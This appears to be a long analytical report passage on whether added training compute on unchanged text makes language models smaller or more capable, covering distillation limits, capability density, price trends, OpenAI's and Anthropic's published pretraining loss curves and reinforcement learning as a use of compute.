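Distillation turns compute into a smaller model without new text, but the student gets its advantage from a teacher that was better than anything direct training could produce at the student's size. When the teacher learned from the same text, extra compute must have produced that better teacher first, so even what looks like the best case for the size view depends on a smarter model. In Kim's experiment, the loss fell from 3.57 to 3.32 before any compression, and distillation then raised it by 0.04.

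When a small model is distilled from a better large one, the large model's training is therefore evidence that extra compute improves models, and only the distillation is evidence that it makes them smaller. To establish that extra compute yields nothing except smaller models, someone would have to show that the best large model has stopped improving. The strong size view would then describe the developer's situation correctly, since further compute could only narrow the gap between the large model and those distilled from it.

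A laboratory may keep its teacher private because it is too expensive to run, and release a student as good as last year's flagship at a tenth of the price. Customers then see only a smaller model of equal ability. They can't tell whether the extra compute also produced a smarter model unless they know how good the teacher was.

### How small a model can be

Even a perfect teacher can't make a student of a given size arbitrarily good. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with unlimited text, distillation and ordinary training bring a model of a given size to the same loss, so the limits in Hoffmann's formula should also apply to students. To match a teacher with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a student would need at least 9 billion parameters under the formula's 2022 constants, or 27 billion under the refit. An eightfold reduction, to 8.75 billion, would be just below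 the first limit and far below the second.

Storage capacity is another limit. Allen-Zhu and Li measured it in 2024 by training models on invented biographies and counting how many bits of fact the models had learned. They found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which no rule can compress, in their 2025 paper *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

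To learn K facts, each with M equally likely answers, a model that stores b bits per parameter needs at least

N_min = K × log₂(M) / b

parameters. A billion facts with a million possible answers each come to about 20 billion bits. The same calculation can use the estimates of learnable structure in 15 trillion tokens that follow from Finzi and colleagues' formula, 50 or 90 gigabytes:

| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each |
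|---|---|---|---|
| A billion facts | 20 billion | 5.5 billion | 10 billion |
| Structure in 15 trillion tokens, 2024 refit | 400 billion | 110 billion | 200 billion |
| The same, 2022 constants | 720 billion | 200 billion | 360 billion |

The last two rows are rough, because they combine two uncertain estimates and a model might find a shorter rule for some of that structure, as the looped model did with rule 54. They also describe a model that leaves nothing out. A developer who accepts a model that reasons well but has to look up obscure facts could use a far smaller one.

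Storage hardly limited the student in Kim's experiment. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a student with 300 million parameters can hold between 0.6 and 1.1 billion bits. Specifying the entire training text takes about a billion bits at a loss of 3.57, or 5.2 bits per token. The student could have stored most of its training data word for word, so it had plenty of room for whatever eight teachers had learned from that data. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 29 billion bits, less than a thousandth of the number needed to specify its 15 trillion training tokens. A student with so little room relative to its data would probably keep less than 83% of its teacher's advantage.

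## The falling size and price of models at equal capability

Since 2023, customers have often been able to buy a smaller, cheaper model with the previous year's abilities. This trend is the best everyday evidence that more compute on the same data can produce smaller models of equal ability. But over the same period, developers also collected more text, filtered it better and improved their methods, so the trend alone can't show what extra compute did.

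### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the trend with a ratio they call capability density:

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters, and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

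To find N̂, they trained six small models of 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a formula like Hoffmann's to their loss on correct answers to test questions. They then used larger, finished models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score. Working backwards through both fits, they could convert any model's score into an effective size. The tests covered exam questions, logical reasoning, mathematics and programming.

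Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 openly released base models. The highest density reached by any given date followed

ln ρ_max = A × t + B

where t is the time in days and A is about 0.007, so density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The team called this the densing law. The version they published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

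At that rate, after three years a model with 56 million parameters would match the scores of one with 70 billion. A model that small can store at most about 200 million bits, so the trend can't continue for long on tests that require much factual knowledge.

Density, as defined, also rises when a model trains on more data. Xiao and colleagues calculate N̂ for a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, however many tokens the model under test was trained on. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 82 billion trained on 1 trillion, or 23 billion under the refit. Its density would therefore be about 10, or about 3 under the refit, only because it trained on more text. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to larger and better datasets. Llama 1 trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, less than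 a tenth of Llama 3's total.

Distillation seems to have contributed less than one might expect. Of the compressed models the team compared with their larger originals, only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density. The team suspects that developers had not trained the others for long enough.

Rising density doesn't favour the size view over the improvement view, because if a new model matches an old one at half the size, a new model as large as the old one should beat it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that would run on one unchanged MacBook Pro. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 10 to 47 in the 24 months after May 2024. Some of that gain came from compression. The latest model stores many of its parameters in about two bits each, so a larger model fits in the same memory.

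### Frontier models shrank, then grew again

The largest language models grew from 117 million parameters with GPT-1 to an estimated 1.8 trillion with GPT-4 in 2023. Then the trend reversed. In December 2024, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic keep these sizes secret, so Epoch AI inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The estimate for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

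Overtraining and distillation explain part of the shrinkage. Developers had also made a one-time switch from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's, which favours smaller models. They also had more reason to want cheap tokens, because they wanted models to write long chains of reasoning and generate text for training.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. Frontier models seem to have grown since then, though outsiders can't tell whether they have passed GPT-4. The growth is clear among open models. The best in late 2024 had 70 to 123 billion parameters, and by spring 2026 the largest, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 1.6 trillion.

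*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to infer the size of closed models from the number of obscure facts they know. Its first version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found two serious problems. The code subtracted points for wrong answers but replaced negative scores with zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters and put Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust these figures either, because the result changes so much with the method. Li's current version gives ranges from about a third of each estimate to about three times it. Several closed models may well be larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

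Even by the high estimates, model size has grown far less than compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, which would mean a more than 300-fold rise between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026. Frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to an analysis by the consultancy Omdia cited in BizTechReports (2026). If size changed so little, nearly all the added compute must have gone into processing more tokens, in pretraining or in later stages.

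OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model, in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. But a finished model's coding ability depends heavily on training after pretraining, so this is weak evidence about how much size helps a base model.

### Prices at a fixed level of performance

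For customers, price matters more than size. Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price of matching each one, using data up to early 2025. The table shows some of the models that matched GPT-4's original score on GPQA Diamond, a selection from the GPQA science questions:

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
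| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

Phi 4 cost about 300 times less than GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher. Epoch AI fitted a trend in which the price of this level of performance falls 40-fold per year. Across all the benchmarks and performance levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

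Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) estimates a much slower fall in the cost of reaching a given capability, very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. It warns against relying on the older price data, which don't account for reasoning models and are unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall without the model getting smaller. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell by a factor of only three, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. The saving came from shorter reasoning, and GPT-5.2 may well be the larger model.

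Better chips explain only a small part of the decline. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If buyers get the full benefit and costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year, other causes account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. These include better training, more efficient serving software, shorter answers and changes in profit margins.

### Better data or better models

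Patel and Han (2026) separated two of these causes by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the best-known open training recipe and an open dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which covered model design, the training algorithm and its settings, ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, a collection of web pages selected by a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

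The researchers couldn't compare losses fairly between models trained on different text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy sets of test questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer, better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The two gains hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the gains can be multiplied, which gives a combined factor of about 44. Data account for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

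The data gain probably came from better text, not more of it. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations train a model with 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, has about 9 billion tokens, enough for a run of that size without repetition.

This result makes the falling size of models weak evidence about what extra compute does on unchanged data, because Patel and Han held compute fixed and still got most of the progress by changing the text. The 3.7-fold gain from better recipes also doesn't support the view that extra compute only makes models smaller, because it came from new methods at the same compute. Anyone using the densing law to argue for that view would first have to remove the effects of better text, more text and better methods, and it is unknown what would remain.

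The split could be different for large models. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model can also learn from mediocre text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times. They add that research on recipes has mostly made it possible to train with more compute at all, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

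Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives more reason for caution. His team added several well-known improvements to a model with 165 million parameters and cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, close to Patel and Han's figure. But the field's largest gains appeared only with a lot of compute. He estimates that the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Frontier models may therefore owe more to better methods than the small experiments suggest. They may also owe more to additional text, since Patel and Han say that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times.

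The start-up Magic claims much larger recent gains. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic measured this itself, on its own test data, which include its private code and code it acquired from other start-ups. The saving over the same DeepSeek model was 21-fold on mathematics papers and 120-fold on computer science papers. Magic credits tens of changes to the model's design, the training algorithm, the training task and the choice of data, and doesn't separate their effects. The large difference between subjects suggests that the choice of data mattered a good deal, since Magic favours text useful for programming and AI research.

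### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

All these trends rest on the assumption that two models with the same score can do the same things. The best support for this comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Small and large models with the same loss got about the same scores on common sense, reading comprehension, school mathematics and even general-knowledge questions answered from memory.

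Du and colleagues also found that some abilities appear only below a certain loss. On MMLU and school mathematics, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. This matters for the improvement view because a modest reduction in loss from extra compute could bring a model past such a threshold.

But the small models reached the same loss only by training on far more text. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens has the same loss as a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 50 to 110 billion tokens, depending on the constants. Du and colleagues also used the same kind of text for every model, so their result doesn't cover comparisons between a 2023 model and a 2026 model whose developer chose different text, perhaps to do better on the tests.

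Li's questions about obscure facts provide a newer test. There are 1,400 of them, and they get steadily more obscure, from the capital of Portugal to the year in which a university in Taiwan was founded. Few can be answered by reasoning. Li used 100 open models with known release dates to estimate how fast scores rise over time among models of the same size, and made similar estimates for standard benchmarks from smaller groups of models:

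| Test | Main demand | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 |

The gain on Li's questions is too small to distinguish from zero. If the densing law applied to them, the gain would be 1.29 points a month. A small model from 2026 can therefore match a much larger one from 2023 on scientific reasoning and still know far fewer facts.

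Benjamin and Lawrence, who strongly criticized Li's size estimates, tried hard to overturn this result and couldn't. It held when they compared only models from the same developer or family, and when they changed the scoring. But they reject Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because nobody intended that law to cover recall of rare facts.

This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts general-knowledge scores regardless of model size. The results probably differ because their questions covered better-known facts. A small model can learn those with enough training, but may never reach the loss at which a large model starts to recall obscure ones. The difference hardly matters for some uses, because a model with a search tool can look facts up.

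Small models may have other weaknesses that benchmarks miss. Epoch AI's February article describes heavily distilled models as more brittle and suggests that part of the rapid fall in cost may be an illusion, because these models do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A model probably also needs a minimum size to work reliably on long, varied tasks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimise their models for benchmarks and that many include practice questions in pretraining, which would inflate the densities measured in the study.

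### Spending the savings on capability

A smaller model of equal ability can still make a developer's best system more capable. A model one eighth the size can generate about eight times as many tokens for the same compute. The developer can use the extra tokens for longer reasoning, more attempts at each problem, or more practice answers during later training.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

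P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts raise that chance to 57%. This assumes that a test or checker can pick out the right answer, and that the model doesn't fail in the same way every time. A model that always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the others gains nothing from seven more attempts.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored higher when it reasoned for longer. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, using about 100 times more compute per answer raised its score from around 20% to around 80%, according to figures that the philosopher Toby Ord read off OpenAI's chart and Epoch AI repeats. If the gain is steady on a logarithmic scale, eight times more compute would add about 27 percentage points. Making a model eight times smaller at equal ability would therefore allow a large gain in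 capability if the saved compute went to longer reasoning.

The example has several limits. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, and Ord had only a few data points. AIME answers are short and easy to check, unlike the results of most work. The gain also depends on earlier reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to use long reasoning. And the model can't do some tasks no matter how long it reasons.

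The calculation also assumes that the small model benefits from extra reasoning as much as the large one. In 2024, Epoch AI expected large models to benefit more. It argued that a small model does better when the budget for each answer is small, but that a large one should overtake it as the budget grows, because small models may lose track of a long text or miss complex patterns. If so, the saving would be less than eightfold on the hardest problems.

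Developers have a strong incentive to use savings in this way. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies put their efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models, up to the limit of what they can afford. So a method that only made models smaller would probably still lead to more capable systems, because developers could use the savings for longer reasoning, more practice or a larger model built with the same method.

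## What frontier labs' records show

Sizes, prices and test scores describe finished models, so they mix the effects of pretraining with those of everything a developer does afterwards. The base model's loss measures pretraining more directly, but the leading laboratories long kept it secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, and on 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Both records show that pretraining was still improving models in 2026. Neither company held its data fixed, though, so the records can't show how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

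### A test made of OpenAI's own code

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for publishing. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If the model gives a token probability p, a good coding scheme can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. Likely tokens therefore take very few bits, and a lower loss means a smaller file.

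OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. It judged GPT-4.5 this way too, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models. Public tests have become unreliable for models trained on much of the internet, because their training data often includes the questions or close variants of them.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column gives the (geometric) average probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI takes natural logarithms and averages over tokens in the usual way:

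| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The first model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These losses are far below the roughly 1.8 that Hoffmann's formula gives for large models on general text, presumably because code has a strict grammar and repeats the same names. Small differences in loss add up over a long passage. A model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does, since e^(100 × 0.15) is 3.3 million.

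The link to mathematics resembles the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, where models of every size began to answer exam questions once their loss was low enough. But Du's team trained all its models on one mixture of text. OpenAI's models differ in their later training, and probably also in how much compute they spend on each problem, so those differences may explain part of the mathematical success of the model at 0.76. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Similarly, the trend may suggest that new abilities will appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody can tell from it which abilities those will be.

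### The flat years and the steep one

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the record within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Going from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki describes would take five or six months at the newer rate and about three years at the older one.

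The straight line for the early period falls by 0.022 a year, or between 0.07 and 0.09 over the whole period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, so it accounts for about all of that fall, and the curve was almost flat afterward. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 only about matched it in 2026.

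The compute behind the best models also hardly grew during that flat period, so those years aren't good evidence that pretraining had reached its limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Among the models that used the most compute, training compute grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but those models weren't always the best. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10²⁶-operation model. That threshold is just under three times the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

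So the flat stretch is roughly what we would expect from labs that had stopped scaling up pretraining. It is weak evidence about what would have happened if they had continued.

### Whether the measurements are comparable

The steepness of the break depends partly on how OpenAI counts tokens. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, and that the published losses may not correct for the change. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) explains that equally capable models can have very different losses if their vocabularies differ.

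Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's average loss on it is 0.91. The total loss is then 910. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the new tokenizer might cut the same file into 950. An equally good model would still have a total loss of 910, but its average would be 910/950, or 0.958. If GPT-4o then scored 0.904, it would look almost identical to GPT-4 when it was really about 0.05 better. (The figure of 950 is invented.)

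An uncorrected change would therefore make the flat years look flatter than they were. It would not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had since gone back to shorter tokens.

Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. A small set is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, because every model is tested on the same files and an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. But the whole curve is still based on a small sample of one company's code.

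### What could have bent the curve

OpenAI may simply have gone back to training larger models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to the break in the curve. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger runs followed quickly because OpenAI had acquired much more computing power than its earlier models had used. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a larger run, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months.

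Whether larger runs could be enough depends on the tokenizer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole GPT generation, which suggests about tenfold for the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, gives GPT-4.5's loss as about 0.876. That half step therefore lowered the loss by 0.034, and going on to 0.76 requires a further 0.116:

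| Assumption | Fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Compute needed to reach 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| The losses are comparable as published | 0.034 | 2,600 times GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-4's loss is 0.958 in newer tokens | 0.082 | 26 times GPT-4.5's |

If compute grew fivefold a year, it would have multiplied by about 17 in the 21 months between GPT-4.5's release and Pachocki's post. Larger runs could then explain most of the fall with the invented correction, but only a small part without it. Both calculations tend to overstate the effect of larger runs, because each further tenfold increase in compute usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

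The rest would have to come from better methods or better data. The research Brockman described could have made each operation more productive. OpenAI would then have gained from two years of improvements at once, which would look like a sudden acceleration even if the researchers had worked at a steady pace.

More or better code in the training data would also lower this loss, perhaps without improving the model much elsewhere. OpenAI had a commercial reason to add such code, because Anthropic's models had consistently outperformed its own at programming. Patel and Han attributed about two thirds of pretraining progress in small models to data, so data can have an effect this large.

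AI may also have sped up the research itself. The best evidence concerns Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, although training compute was growing no faster than before. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. It also thought that other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, but it redacted the details.

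That assessment measured progress by capability scores, which can rise for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread with recent additions, argues that Anthropic may only have repeated what OpenAI did earlier. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough.

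Anthropic's loss curve helps a little in choosing between these explanations. If AI assistance were speeding up pretraining research everywhere, we would expect both companies' losses to start falling faster at about the same time. After Anthropic published its curve, METR added that the company's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI was mostly catching up, and that some cause common to both labs had a smaller effect. The common cause could be AI assistance, but it could just as well be new data centres.

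### None of these records holds data fixed

Raschka is right that the losses show no plateau, but the published losses don't include the comparison that matters for the improvement view, which is between models trained on the same text with different amounts of compute. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, OpenAI could have changed the size of its models, the amount and choice of text, the number of passes, the use of generated text and the training algorithm. If the loss fell because OpenAI chose better code to train on, that would support neither view. If it fell because a larger model was trained on the same text, that would support the improvement view directly. A lab that had started repeating its text and still cut its loss by 0.15 would provide stronger evidence for that view than any experiment so far.

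OpenAI could answer most of the question by training one more model on the text it used for GPT-4, with 2026 methods and compute. It would be cheaper to publish the unique token count, epochs and compute behind each point on the chart. Outsiders could then fit a scaling law to frontier models instead of extrapolating from models a thousand times smaller.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in a reply to Pachocki. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each lab measures loss on its own data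 and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Kaplan's main point is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. oaoage reports these examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
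|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3, 22 points apart, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The gap is large, given that Epoch AI, on its own version of the index, puts GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released almost three years later, 30 points higher at 156.

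Pretraining loss describes only the base model, so GPT-4o and o1 would have the same loss if OpenAI built both on the same base model. In that case, the table measures how much later training added to a given base model.

It also contains some evidence that loss matters. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite its lower loss, but it lacked o3's training in long reasoning. GPT-4o also lacked that training, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. This comparison covers only two models, and OpenAI may have improved other parts of their later training in the nine months between them. Still, lower loss and reinforcement learning both seem to add capability, and a developer can combine them.

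The labs disagree about what to do with these numbers. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits on loss and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that this would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and that a developer could shift its measured loss by changing the training mixture or the test format. The second objection also applies to using the curves for science, because a change in the mixture would look the same on a chart as a more capable base model.

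### Reinforcement learning as a use for compute

Reinforcement learning gives a developer something to do with compute when there is no new text. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model marks each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable. One common method compares each attempt with the average of its group:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Here r_i is the mark for attempt i and r̄ is the average mark. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts get A = 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it in the failed ones, in proportion to A.

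If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works on tasks that the model sometimes completes, and a better base model has more such tasks. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 0.8% to 57%. A lower pretraining loss might thus bring a task within reach of reinforcement learning even if it hardly changes the base model's own score.

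The developer with a 10-billion-parameter model, 200 billion tokens of data and ten times the old compute could spend the additional 1.08 × 10²³ operations on this kind of practice. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter, so the budget covers about 1.35 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 135 million attempts, or about 17 million groups of eight. With 100,000 tasks, the developer would go through the full set about 170 times.

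Training can run short of tasks instead of text. As the model improves, it succeeds on every attempt at more and more of its tasks, and it stops learning from those tasks. Epoch AI says that scaling up later training requires a lot of high-quality data and many practice environments, which take time to build.

### Whether graded tasks count as new data

Graded tasks break the same-data condition used so far, but the grades add very little information. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, so 135 million attempts provide at most 135 million bits. At a loss of 2.13, encoding the developer's 200 billion tokens takes about 600 billion bits, more than 4,000 times as many. Nearly all the compute goes into producing and studying the attempts.

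Whether training meets the same-data condition depends more on the source of the marks than on their number. A program that checks mathematical proofs applies a short list of fixed rules, which the training text may well already contain. If the model also invents the problems, no new observation of the world enters training, and the marks are computed, just as one can compute that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Such training very nearly meets the condition.

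Software tests contain new information about what people want, because the person who writes them decides what the program should do. User ratings and expert answers also contain such information. A model that practises on a real website or in a laboratory can learn facts that nobody has written down.

Most developers use a mixture of these, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is not clean evidence for the improvement view. It does show that a developer can greatly improve a model without more pretraining text. Even if all graded tasks count as new data, their supply has different limits from the supply of web text, because developers can write more tasks and increasingly can use models to write them.

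### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's choices in 2025 show how attractive this use of compute became. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. The publication Transformer reports that GPT-4.5 disappointed many people and strengthened the belief that scaling was over.

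Epoch AI explains the decision with rough figures. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more on pretraining than on everything after it. For a model like GPT-4.5, that might mean $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the rest. The new reasoning methods made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would reduce the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI stresses that the factor of ten is estimated from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

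Better post-training gave the same ability with less pretraining, which resembles the view that more compute leads to smaller models of equal ability. But OpenAI used the compute this saved to build a model that was better than GPT-4.5 at programming and search.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the practice data, because every trial takes longer with a larger model and it was under pressure from competitors. The smaller model was also cheaper to run, although OpenAI could have got that advantage by distilling a large model. GPT-5's lower training compute is therefore weak evidence on whether larger base models had stopped being useful. The GPT-5 figure also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all its research rose from about $5 billion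 in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

This approach could not last because the compute for this later training was, by one estimate, growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of the pretraining budget to matching it in eight months, and after that each further tripling would roughly triple the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and thought GPT-6 had a good chance of exceeding GPT-4.5's compute. The steep fall in loss in 2026 is consistent with larger runs, though better data or methods could also have produced it.

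### Faster pretraining without faster test scores

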